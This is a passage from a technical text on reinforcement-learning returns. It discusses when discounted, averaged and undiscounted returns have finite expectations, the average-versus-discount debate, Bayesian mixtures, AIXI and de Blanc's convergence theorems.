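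Majeed's condition doesn't restrict the sign of the weights, but the proof depends on it. The weights $1, -1/2, 1/3, -1/4, \dots$ add up to $\ln 2$, so they meet the condition. If the environment gives a reward of 1 at each step with a positive weight and 0 at the others, the return is $1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + \cdots = \infty$.

The weights need not be summable for the return to be admissible. If all weights are 1, their sum is infinite, but the return is still admissible for an agent with a constant risk of death. The upper bound requires only that the return would be admissible if every reward were 1. This condition is also necessary if the rewards never fall below some $c > 0$, because $G_n$ is then at least $c\,\Gamma_n$.

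Majeed introduces discounting as a way to get an admissible return "without any further assumptions on the reward sequence". That is correct, but the condition depends on the environment $\mu$, so random weights can give an admissible return in one environment and not in another. Suppose the agent can see a lamp, and a reward has weight 1 if the lamp has stayed on until then and 0 otherwise. If the lamp goes out with probability 0.1 after each reward, the expected sum of the weights is at most 10. If the lamp never goes out and every reward is 1, the return is infinite.

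Random weights make the return admissible in every environment, for all rewards between 0 and 1, only if a single number $C$ satisfies $\Gamma_n \le C$ on every infinite history. Suppose no such number exists. Then for each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ there is an infinite history $\omega_k$ on which the weights add up to at least $2^k$. Let $\omega_k$ occur with probability $2^{-k}$. Some environment and policy produce this distribution, since it determines the probability of each percept and each action given what came before. If every reward is 1, the expected return is at least $1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty$.

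### Discount factors of 1 and above

Random weights arise when the discount factor varies from one transition to the next. The weight of a reward is then the product of the factors leading up to it. The models in *Dynamic Programming* (2024) allow the factor to depend on the current state, the action and the next state. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, uses transition-dependent factors to describe tasks that end and tasks that continue forever in one formalism.

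For example, let the factor be 1 on every transition within a game and 0 on the transition that follows its last reward. The weights then add up to the number of rewards left in the game. Majeed's condition requires the expected value of this number to be bounded, and the same bound must hold for every policy.

The weights can have a finite sum even when some factors are 1, provided smaller factors occur often enough. Suppose no factor exceeds 1, and any $N$ transitions in a row include at least one with a factor of at most $\gamma < 1$. Dividing the run into blocks of $N$ steps, as for runs that end, shows that the weights add up to at most $N/(1-\gamma)$ on every infinite history. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $N = 2$, the bound is 20. But if the agent can keep repeating a loop in which every factor is 1, the weights stop shrinking. If the loop also contains a positive reward, the agent can collect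 that reward forever at the same weight, and the return is inadmissible.

Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, even allow factors above 1. Economists use such factors to model periods of near-zero interest rates, and one study of government spending they cite uses a factor of 1.02. Stachurski and Zhang assume that the factors follow a random process the agent can't influence. They require "eventual discounting", meaning that for some number of steps $N$, the largest expected product of the next $N$ factors, over all starting states of this process, is below 1. The same division into blocks shows that the expected sum of the weights is finite. For example, if the factors alternate between 1.02 and 0.9, each pair multiplies to 0.918, and the weights add up to at most $(1 + 1.02)/(1 - 0.918) \approx 24.6$.

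If the factors are independent draws from one distribution, eventual discounting holds exactly when their mean is below 1. Suppose each factor is 1.1 or 0.8 with equal probability. The mean is 0.95 and the expected sum of the weights is $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, although a long enough run of 1.1s can make the actual sum exceed any given bound.

If the two values are 1.5 and 0.6, the mean is 1.05, so the expected weight grows by 5% per step and the expected sum is infinite. But the weights almost surely shrink towards zero, because in the long run the two values occur about equally often and their product is 0.9. With a reward of 1 at every step, the return is therefore almost surely finite but has an infinite expectation.

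Stachurski and Zhang contrast their condition, eventual discounting, with one that Schäl used in 1975, which directly assumes that expected discounted rewards are finite under every policy that depends only on the current state and time. They consider Schäl's condition impractical because it restricts all parts of the model at once. The same objection applies to simply assuming that a return is admissible. Eventual discounting is easier to check because it involves only the discount factors, but it requires that the agent not influence them.

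### Unbounded rewards

Bounded rewards do not secure a finite undiscounted sum, and a finite discounted sum does not require them. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the future rewards are $1, 2, 3, \dots$. One can think of these as a stream of 1 per step that starts now, another that starts one step later, and so on. The streams are worth 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, so

$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} m \cdot 0.9^{m-1} = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9} = 100.$$

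Ten steps later the future rewards are $11, 12, 13, \dots$ and the return is 200. The return process is admissible because the return is finite at each step, although no single bound works for all steps.

If the $m$-th future reward is $2^m$, its discounted value is $2 \cdot 1.8^{m-1}$, which grows with $m$, so the sum diverges. Rewards that grow by a factor $g$ per step have a finite discounted sum exactly when $0.9g < 1$. If the first reward is 1 and rewards grow by 10% per step, the discounted sum is $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$, the same as for the rewards $1, 2, 3, \dots$. With 12% growth, the sum is infinite.

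Power-law weights allow much less growth in the rewards. With the weights $1/m^2$, the rewards $1, 2, 3, \dots$ give the divergent sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$, but rewards of $\sqrt{m}$ give a return of about 2.61.

When rewards are non-negative and depend on the agent's actions, every policy has a finite expected return if there are numbers $b_m$ such that no policy's expected reward $m$ steps ahead exceeds $b_m$, and the sum $w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + \cdots$ is finite. The expected return of every policy is then at most this sum. Individual rewards can be unbounded, as long as large ones are rare enough.

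This test can fail even though the return is admissible, because different policies may collect the largest rewards at different steps. Suppose the agent can claim a prize once, and the prize starts at 1 and grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ its discounted value is always 1, so no policy has an expected return above 1. But each $b_m$ has to allow for the policy that claims the prize at step $m$, so $w_m b_m$ is at least 1 for every $m$, and the sum diverges.

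## Returns defined as averages

Discounting keeps the return finite by giving later rewards less weight. Another way is to divide the total reward by the number of rewards. If each reward is between 0 and 1, so is the average, but over an infinite future the average may not converge as more rewards are added. Majeed's thesis includes one averaged return over a finite horizon and one over an infinite horizon.

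### Averages up to a horizon

The truncated average covers the next $T_n$ rewards, where $T_n$ is the horizon:

$$G_n = \frac{1}{T_n} \sum_{m=1}^{T_n} R_{n+m}.$$

The horizon can differ from one history to another, but the history up to step $n$, including the action chosen at that step, must determine it. Majeed gives the example of a human who tells the agent how far ahead to look. For any finite horizon, the return is an average of $T_n$ terms, none above 1, so it is at most 1 on every infinite history and therefore admissible in every environment.

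Without division by $T_n$, the sum of rewards may not be admissible. If every reward is 1, the sum equals the horizon $T_n$, so it is admissible exactly when the expected horizon has a finite upper bound over all policies. With finitely many percepts and actions, there are only finitely many histories of length $n$, so this condition holds if each one determines a finite horizon. It can fail if the horizon depends on later events. Suppose a task lasts $2^k$ steps, where $k$ is the number of flips until a fair coin lands tails, and the flips happen during the task. As in the St Petersburg game, the expected length is infinite, so the expected sum is infinite too, although the average is 1 on every run.

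Majeed says that his formula covers episodic tasks, which end and start again, but strictly it covers only those in which the history at step $n$ already determines when the episode ends. Chess doesn't meet this condition, because the length of a game usually depends on moves that neither player has made yet.

Dividing by the horizon can also reverse a preference. Suppose the first action sets the horizon to either one step with a reward of 1 or 100 steps with a reward of 0.9 each. The second option has the larger sum, 90 against 1, but the smaller average. If the horizon is always the same number of steps ahead, the agent may keep changing its plans, like the agent that counts only the next two rewards and never leaves. Hutter notes that game-playing programs often use such a moving horizon because it keeps the search small.

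### Averages that never settle

The long-run average avoids a fixed horizon by letting the horizon $T$ grow without bound. Let $A_T$ be the average of the next $T$ rewards. If $A_T$ converges, its limit is the obvious choice for the return. But $A_T$ may not converge, even when every reward is 0 or 1. Hutter gives the example of alternating blocks of 1s and 0s whose lengths double: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on.

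| Block just completed | Steps so far | 1s so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

Each block is one step longer than all earlier blocks together, so by its end it makes up just over half of the steps averaged. The average is exactly 1/3 after every block of 0s and approaches 2/3 after the blocks of 1s. If the block lengths are instead 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, each new block makes up a shrinking share of the steps, and the average converges to 1/2.

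Majeed writes that the ordinary limit needs some connectedness in the environment, for example that the agent can recover from its mistakes. That doesn't guarantee the limit exists when policies may use the whole history. If each reward equals the agent's latest action, the agent can recover from any mistake in one step, but it can still produce the doubling blocks by choosing its actions in that order.

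### The lower limit

Majeed therefore uses the lower limit, written "lim inf":

$$G_n = \liminf_{T \to \infty} A_T.$$

The lower limit of the averages is the limit, as $N$ grows, of the greatest lower bound of $A_N, A_{N+1}, \ldots$. This limit exists because the bound never exceeds 1 and can only rise or stay the same as earlier averages drop out. For the doubling blocks, the lower limit is 1/3. If the averages converge, the lower limit equals the ordinary limit. Since the lower limit always exists and lies between 0 and 1, the return is admissible in every environment.

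In a footnote, Majeed calls using the lower limit a "cheap trick" and doubts whether it orders policies meaningfully. He expects it to extend undiscounted reinforcement learning to a few more environments, but leaves open which ones. His doubt is reasonable. The upper limit, defined the same way from least upper bounds, also always exists, so admissibility gives no reason to prefer either limit, and the two can rank policies in opposite orders. The doubling blocks score 1/3 under the lower limit and 2/3 under the upper limit, so a steady reward of 1/2 ranks above them under the lower limit and below them under the upper.

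It also matters whether one takes the expectation before or after the lower limit. For non-negative rewards, Fatou's inequality states that

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\left[\liminf_{T \to \infty} A_T\right] \le \liminf_{T \to \infty} \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[A_T].$$

The greatest lower bound of the averages from $A_N$ onwards is no larger than any of them, so its expectation is no larger than any of their expectations. Letting $N$ tend to infinity gives the inequality.

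The expected lower limit of the average reward can differ from the lower limit of the expected average. Suppose a fair coin at the start decides whether the agent receives the doubling blocks or the same blocks with 0s and 1s swapped. The average reward has a lower limit of 1/3 in both cases, so the expected lower limit is 1/3. But the expected reward at every step is 1/2, so the lower limit of the expected average is 1/2. An agent offered a steady reward of 0.4 instead should accept it under Majeed's definition, but refuse it if the expectation is taken before the lower limit.

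Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, take the expectation before the limit. They consider only finite Markov decision processes and stationary policies, which choose actions by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. In this setting the running average converges almost surely, so the order makes no difference. In some larger problems, the order also doesn't affect the optimal value. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) identifies a class of decision problems in which the optimal value under long-run average payoffs equals the uniform value, which a single strategy can nearly achieve over every sufficiently long horizon.

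### Indifference to delay

A long-run average does not depend on any finite stretch of rewards. If an agent receives nothing for a million steps and 1 at every step after that, its average after $T$ steps is $(T - 1{,}000{,}000)/T$. This is 0.999 after a billion steps and tends to 1, the same limit as for an agent that received 1 from the start. Losing infinitely many rewards may also leave the long-run average unchanged. An agent that misses the reward at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has missed 1,000 rewards after a million steps, but its average still tends to 1.

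Suppose an agent receives 0 at each step while it waits and 1 at every step once it starts work. Its long-run average is 1 no matter when it starts, so at every step it is optimal to plan to start at the next one. An agent that always postpones in this way never starts, and its average is 0. Majeed and Hutter call such agents lazy.

The average breaks some ties between infinite sums. Of the three policies that Legg and Hutter compare, the steady policy scores 1, while the late starter and the coin flipper both score 0.5. The late starter's permanent lead of 2,400 disappears in the average. The average is 0 whenever the undiscounted sum is finite, because a finite total divided by a growing number of steps tends to 0. In the job that ends with probability 0.1 after each day of work, working has an expected total of 10 and doing nothing has a total of 0, but both average 0.

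### The dispute over discounting

Early experiments comparing average and discounted returns gave mixed results. Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested R-learning, which maximises the average reward, against Q-learning, the best-studied discounted method. After fine-tuning, R-learning could do better than Q-learning in both test domains. But it was sensitive to how the agent explored, and could get stuck repeating a suboptimal cycle of actions.

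Hutter objects to a fixed geometric discount because for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He doesn't recommend maximising the average either, because it may not exist and makes agents lazy. He compares the average with a normalised return, which is the discounted return divided by the sum of the remaining weights. He proves that if the normalised return converges as time goes to infinity and the long-run average exists, the two limits are equal. This holds for every bounded reward sequence and all summable weights that never increase.

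The average reward and the discounted value can each converge without the other. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have an average of 1/2, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted value keeps alternating between 0.526 and 0.474. For the doubling blocks, the average doesn't converge, but the weights $1/(k \ln^2 k)$ extend so far ahead that the discounted value converges to 1/2. With weights such as $1/(k(k+1))$, whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, either both limits exist or neither does.

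Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, go further and reject discounting as an objective for tasks that never end. In a finite Markov decision process, at least one policy has the highest discounted value in every state. But large problems require function approximation, which represents policies compactly but leaves out many of them, usually including the best one. The remaining policies may each be better in some states and worse in others, and in that case none of them is the best.

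Suppose an agent alternates between rooms A and B but can't tell them apart. Going left pays 0.95 in room A and nothing in room B, while going right pays 1 in room B and nothing in room A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are:

| Policy | Value in room A | Value in room B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.475 |
| Always right | 4.74 | 5.26 | 0.500 |

Left is better in room A and right is better in room B, but right has the higher average reward. Weighting each room's value by the share of time the agent spends there gives 4.75 for left and 5 for right, which are the average rewards times $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. Naik and colleagues point out that this holds in general, so with these weights $\gamma$ has no effect on which policy is best.

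One could instead use the value at the start, which is also a single number for each policy, so the title of Naik and colleagues' paper is too strong. They consider this option but reject it because it gives too much importance to the early part of an endless life. That is an objection to what the discounted objective rewards, and someone who cares more about early rewards needn't accept it. The paper's argument also relies on the share of time spent in each state. If histories serve as states, no state recurs and these shares don't exist, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to general reinforcement learning.

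Naik and colleagues also show that a discounting agent may fail to maximise its average reward. In their example, the agent chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that arrives after five steps. If the agent returns to the same choice every five steps and the 2 arrives on the fifth, the average rewards per step are 0.2 and 0.4. A discounting agent takes the 1 whenever $2\gamma^4 < 1$, that is, when $\gamma$ is below about 0.84. For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, a long enough loop makes the agent choose the smaller reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop of 100 steps is long enough.

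Discounting can keep an agent from going to a goal it could easily reach. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent starts at one end of a row of six squares, with the goal at the other end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and staying put costs 1 per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going to the goal has a discounted cost of 11.4 and staying has a discounted cost of 10, so the agent stays. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted costs are 13.1 and 20, so the agent goes to the goal.

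The usual reply is to choose $\gamma$ close enough to 1. In every finite Markov decision process, some policy is optimal for all $\gamma$ above a critical value. Such a policy, called Blackwell-optimal, also maximises the average reward. Naik and colleagues answer that the critical value depends on the unknown environment, and that most algorithms for discounted values become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

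Dewanto and Gallagher examine both sides. They list several advantages of discounting:

- Its theory holds for every finite Markov decision process, whereas methods for the average often have to assume that the process settles into the same set of states wherever it starts.
- Repeated updates converge to the true discounted values, while the basic version of the same procedure may fail to converge for the average.
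- Estimates vary less, although they are biased.

They nevertheless find an artificial discount factor troublesome, because results often depend heavily on its value. They favour a family of criteria, due to Veinott, that compares policies first by their average and then breaks ties by finer differences. The second criterion in the family already penalises delay. If an agent receives nothing for $D$ steps and 1 at every step from then on, its discounted return is

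$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - (1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{D-1}).$$

The first term reflects the average of 1. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the second tends to $-D$, so a delay of a million steps subtracts a million in the limit. These criteria share the guarantee that Blackwell-optimal policies exist, but it holds only for finite Markov decision processes. In the cash-in environment, the best time to cash in grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for all $\gamma$ close to 1.

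Later work on endless tasks has often agreed with Naik and colleagues. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes discounting as a "crutch" for optimising long-term average performance, but remarks that few deep learning algorithms optimise that average. Majeed sees merits and faults in both returns and considers the choice between them unsettled.

### Comparing totals directly

Overtaking criteria compare the expected totals of two policies after the same number of steps, without discounting or averaging, to see which stays ahead. A policy is overtaking optimal if, against every other policy, the lower limit of its lead is at least 0. The late starter now beats the coin flipper because its lead stays at 2,400, and an agent that starts work at once beats one that waits a million steps.

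*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) applies the same idea to reaching a goal. One strategy overtakes another if, from some time on, it is always more likely to have reached the goal already. If one strategy succeeds with probability 1/2 at each step and another with probability 1/3, both almost surely succeed eventually, but the first overtakes the second.

Sometimes neither policy stays ahead. If one repeatedly receives rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 and the other 0, 1, 1, 0, the first policy's lead in total reward cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) discusses two ways to weaken the criterion. One, common in studies of economic growth, accepts any policy that no other policy overtakes. The other, average overtaking, averages the leads over time, so these two policies tie. With finitely many states and actions, average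 overtaking optimality is equivalent to a criterion that compares discounted returns as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

Overtaking criteria rank policies without giving each infinite history a score. They therefore define no return process, and the question of admissibility doesn't arise.

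## Beliefs over many environments

Majeed's condition assumes a fixed environment, but an agent that has to learn doesn't know which environment it is in. A return can be admissible in every environment the agent considers possible and still have an infinite expectation once the agent averages over them. Whether this happens depends on how fast the bounds grow from one environment to the next and on how much weight the agent gives each.

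### Separate and common bounds

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a class of environments. If a return process is admissible in each of them, every environment has its own bound. A common bound is a single finite number $B$ that works for the whole class:

$$\sup_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} \, \sup_\pi \, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu[G_n] \le B.$$

In a finite class, the largest of the separate bounds is a common bound, but an infinite class may have no common bound. For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step while it is alive, and its risk of death per step is $1/k$ in environment $k$. Its expected total reward is then $k$, which is finite in each environment but unbounded across the class.

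Returns with fixed summable discount weights and average returns have a common bound for all environments, because they are bounded on every infinite history. The undiscounted sum has a common bound only if one restricts the class of environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* excludes divergent sums, but this isn't enough, because the totals can still grow without limit across environments. The paper doesn't need a common bound, because it compares two agents by which collects more in each environment and doesn't average the totals.

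### Finite returns with an infinite average

A Bayesian agent gives each environment $\nu$ a prior weight $w_\nu$ and plans as if it were in a single environment, the Bayesian mixture $\xi$. Write $\nu(h)$ for the product of the environment's factors in the probability of a history $h$, leaving out the policy's factors. Then

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(h).$$

Suppose environment $k$ pays a reward of 1 at each of the $2^k$ steps after the opening percept, and 0 from then on, whatever the agent does. The return $G_1$ is therefore $2^k$ on every infinite history that environment $k$ can produce. If the prior weights are $2^{-k}$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, the expected return in the mixture is

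$$\mathbb{E}^\pi_\xi[G_1] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k} \cdot 2^k = \infty.$$

This is the St Petersburg game again, except that the agent's uncertainty about its environment replaces the coin. The agent collects a finite total whichever environment it is in.

Even as the agent learns, its expected remaining reward stays infinite until the first step without a reward, when it drops to 0. For example, after 100 rewards the agent can rule out environments 1 to 6, which give at most 64. Environment 7 then has probability 1/2 and 28 rewards left, environment 8 has probability 1/4 and 156 left, and environment 9 has probability 1/8 and 412 left. These contribute 14, 39 and 51.5 to the expected remaining reward, and the contributions of later environments approach 64, so the sum is infinite.

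Ties at infinity occur again in the mixture. If the agent can choose at the start to halve all its rewards, its expected return is $\infty$ whether or not it does so.

A prior with weights $3 \cdot 4^{-k}$, which also add up to 1, would avoid the problem, because the expected return is then $3(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots) = 3$. More generally, if a non-negative return is bounded by $B_k$ in environment $k$, the mixture is admissible whenever $\sum_k w_k B_k$ is finite. For any countable list of environments, each with its own bound, some positive weights make this sum finite, but one has to know the bounds before choosing the weights.

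### Why a common bound survives mixing

Multiplying $\xi(h)$ by the policy's factors shows that $\xi^\pi(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu^\pi(h)$ for every finite history. As with mixture policies, equality on cylinder sets extends to all events, so for a non-negative return

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi_\xi[G_n] = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu[G_n] \le \sum_\nu w_\nu B \le B.$$

The last step uses only that the weights sum to at most 1. The bound holds for every policy, so the return is admissible in the mixture for any prior.

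Without a common bound on the expected returns, some prior allows an infinite expected return. For each $k$, the class contains an environment $\nu_k$ in which some policy $\pi_k$ has an expected return of at least $4^k$. If $\nu_k$ has prior weight $2^{-k}$ and the agent follows a mixture policy that gives $\pi_k$ weight $2^{-k}$, then $\nu_k$ and $\pi_k$ occur together with probability $4^{-k}$. Each $k$ therefore contributes at least 1 to the expected return, making it infinite. So for non-negative returns, the expected return is finite under every prior and policy if and only if there is a common bound.

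The linearity behind the first proof is a theorem in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, along with a companion result about the optimal value:

$$V^*_\xi \le \sum_\nu w_\nu V^*_\nu.$$

An agent that knows its environment can choose the best policy for it, while an agent in the mixture needs one policy for all of them. The weighted average of the optimal values can therefore be infinite even when the mixture is admissible. Suppose environment $k$ gives $2^k$ rewards of 1 if the agent stops at exactly step $k$, and nothing otherwise. With weights $2^{-k}$, the average is $1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty$. But a policy that stops at step $j$ is right with probability $2^{-j}$ and then receives $2^j$, so its expected return is 1. No policy does better, so the mixture is admissible.

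After a history $h$, Bayes' rule changes the agent's weight on each environment $\nu$ from $w_\nu$ to $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves, for discounted returns, that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, using the updated weights. So if the policy's value after $h$ is at most $B$ in every environment, it is also at most $B$ in the mixture.

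### AIXI and the universal prior

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) define it as a policy that maximises the expected discounted return in the universal mixture, a Bayesian mixture of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but it shows what a learner with almost no prior restrictions would do.

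The universal prior favours simple environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) measures the complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and gives the environment the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.

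With the undiscounted sum, the expected return in this mixture is infinite under every policy. One trivial reason is that an environment giving a reward of 1 forever has positive weight, because a very short program describes it. Excluding all environments with infinite totals doesn't solve the problem, because a short program can also produce an enormous finite total. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a string of a trillion zeros, which a program with a simple loop can print.

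Environments that give a reward of 1 per step for $2^k$ steps can have programs that are identical except for the number $k$. A program can encode $k$ by repeating each of its binary digits and adding a two-bit end mark. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, so this takes 22 bits. If the rest of the program takes 500 bits, the environment with $k = 1000$ has a weight of at least $2^{-522}$. Its total reward is $2^{1000}$, so it contributes at least $2^{478}$ to the expected return. In general, the weight falls no faster than a constant times $1/k^2$, while the total reward doubles each time $k$ increases by 1.

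Legg and Hutter point out that switching to another programming language changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant number of bits. The weights then change by at most a constant factor, so an infinite expected return stays infinite. The choice of language can still matter a great deal for other purposes, and Alexander and colleagues call it "highly nontrivial".

AIXI avoids the problem through its return. Leike and Hutter assume summable discount weights and rewards between 0 and 1, which gives a common bound. Legg and Hutter instead restrict the class to reward-summable environments, whose total reward never exceeds 1. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

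$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected total reward. Each value is at most 1 and so is the sum of the weights, so no agent scores above 1. AIXI, with the same class and the undiscounted sum, has the highest score. Any other common bound would also have kept the scores finite. But if each environment only had to have some finite cap of its own, the class would include the environments that pay for $2^k$ steps, and every agent would score $\infty$.

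### De Blanc's theorems

Two papers by Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, show that no prior with computable lower bounds can give unbounded returns a finite expectation if it assigns positive probability to every computable environment. Under these conditions, a prior that shrinks faster than the universal one doesn't help, even though weights of $3 \cdot 4^{-k}$ worked where $2^{-k}$ failed.

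In the simpler setting of de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent has tested finitely many inputs and considers a new one, $x$. It cares about the output through a utility function $U$, and it makes these assumptions about its hypotheses and its utility:

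- Every computable function that fits the tested inputs has positive probability.
- A program can calculate, for each such function's place in a list of all programs, a positive lower bound on its probability.
- The size of $U$ is at least as large as some computable function that has no upper bound.

The theorem states that the sum defining the expected utility of $x$ does not converge. Its proof uses $B(j)$, the largest output that any of the first $j$ programs produces on input $x$, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function $F$ is always larger than $B$. If one were, one could write a program that outputs $F(p)$, where $p$ is the program's own number in the list. Then $B(p)$ would be at least $F(p)$, a contradiction. A similar argument shows that $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

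De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis about the environment that agrees with all the tested inputs. For any other input $x$, the hypothesis runs the program on $x$ and returns a number whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the program's output. Some hypothesis built from the first $j$ programs therefore has a utility of absolute value at least $B(j)$. The second assumption gives a computable lower bound on that hypothesis's probability. So for infinitely many $j$, the probability times the absolute value of the utility is at least 1. The sum for the expected utility contains infinitely many of these terms, so it cannot converge.

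De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The earlier remedy of choosing the weights after the bounds fails here because no program can compute bounds for all the payoffs.

The second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), adds actions. The agent and the environment interact forever, and utility is defined on the infinite sequence of percepts. The prior satisfies the same kind of assumption as before. The utility function must be "computably unbounded from above", meaning that for any level of utility, a program can find a finite percept sequence that guarantees at least that much, however the sequence continues. The expected utility of every policy is then either $+\infty$ or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy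 is undefined.

The proof builds environments that ignore the agent's actions and output a fixed sequence with very high utility, so the same environments work for every policy. The proof also works after any history that still leaves the utility unbounded, because the environments can begin by reproducing everything the agent has seen.

Expected utility can be infinite even when utility grows slowly. Suppose utility is the base-10 logarithm of the step at which a lamp first lights up, and 0 if the lamp never does. A lamp that lights at step $10^{100}$ then gives a utility of only 100. But programs can delay the lamp so long that even the logarithm grows faster than their prior probabilities shrink, so every policy has infinite expected utility until the lamp lights.

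Cancelling the environments that treat policies alike is not enough to rank the policies either. Some environments delay the lamp enormously only if the first action is left, and others only if it is right. Both groups contribute infinitely many terms of size at least 1, so the difference between going left and going right has the form $\infty - \infty$.

De Blanc suggests four ways out:

- The agent's utility could depend on the world itself instead of on percepts. The theorem then no longer applies, although de Blanc thinks a more general version might.
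- The utility function could be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is unbounded but, he says, has a finite expectation.
- The agent could consider fewer environments.
- The utility function could be bounded, which he calls perhaps the simplest approach.

The example for the second way out works if program number $i$ has a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$, as in a prior that de Blanc describes, but not with the universal prior. Under the universal prior, environments that display an $l$-digit binary number and then only zeros have a total weight of at least a constant times $1/l^2$. Most of their sequences have a complexity of about $l$ or more, so each $l$ contributes at least a constant times $1/l$, and the sum over all $l$ is infinite.

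Bounding the utility function always keeps expected utility finite, since it gives a common bound, but it changes the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent replaces its total reward $T$ by $T/(T+100)$, with a value of 1 for an infinite total. This keeps the order of all finite totals. A certain total of 100 has utility 0.5, while an even chance of a million or nothing has an expected utility of about 0.49995. The agent therefore takes the certain 100, although the gamble's expected total is 5,000 times as large. This is a serious drawback for someone who values total reward in proportion to its size.

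### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

Some programs in the universal mixture produce a few percepts and then run forever without producing another. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the mixture has to include these programs because no algorithm can filter them out. As a result, the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1, so the mixture is not quite an environment in the sense used so far.

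Functions of this kind are called semimeasures. For sequences of symbols, a semimeasure $\nu$ satisfies

$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa),$$

where $xa$ is the string $x$ followed by the symbol $a$. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) emphasises, $\nu(x)$ stands for the probability that the sequence begins with $x$, not that $x$ occurs somewhere in it. The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at $x$. Wyeth and Hutter give an example that assigns 1 to the empty string and only 1/4 to each of the two possible first bits, so half of the probability is missing at the start. After that nothing more is lost, and the bits behave like flips of a fair coin.

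The loss can be read as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent means death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one ordinary probability measure on finite and infinite sequences fits this reading, and that it gives each finite sequence $x$ a probability equal to the loss at $x$. Expected returns then make sense once finite histories also have returns, usually the sum of the rewards up to the end.

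A constant risk of death makes the undiscounted sum admissible in a single environment, but not in the universal mixture, because the mixture also includes safe environments. Suppose an agent that receives 1 at every step gives equal weight to a risk of 0.1 per step and to no risk at all. The risky environment has an expected total of 10, but the safe one makes the average infinite. The agent can never observe its own death, the one event that would favour the risky environment, so its belief shifts towards safety as it survives. After 20 steps, the probability of the risky environment has fallen from 50% to about 11%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its immediate risk of death tends to 0 as long as it survives, whatever the true risk.

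On the other reading, the loss represents ignorance about how the missing probability is distributed over the possible continuations. The semimeasure then stands for a set of probability measures, called a credal set. Each measure in the set gives every event at least the probability that the semimeasure does. In the example with the missing half, the probability that the first bit is 1 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

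### The Choquet integral

Wyeth and Hutter compute expected utilities on this reading with the Choquet integral, which extends the area formula for expectations to semimeasures. For a return $f$ and the set $\Omega$ of all infinite histories, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db + \int_{-\infty}^0 \big[\nu(f \ge b) - \nu(\Omega)\big]\,db.$$

The second integral matters only if $f$ can be negative. The missing probability at $x$ counts towards $\nu(f \ge b)$ only if every infinite continuation of $x$ has a return of at least $b$. The integral therefore assigns a broken-off history the lowest return of any continuation. For bounded returns, the integral equals the lowest expected return over the credal set.

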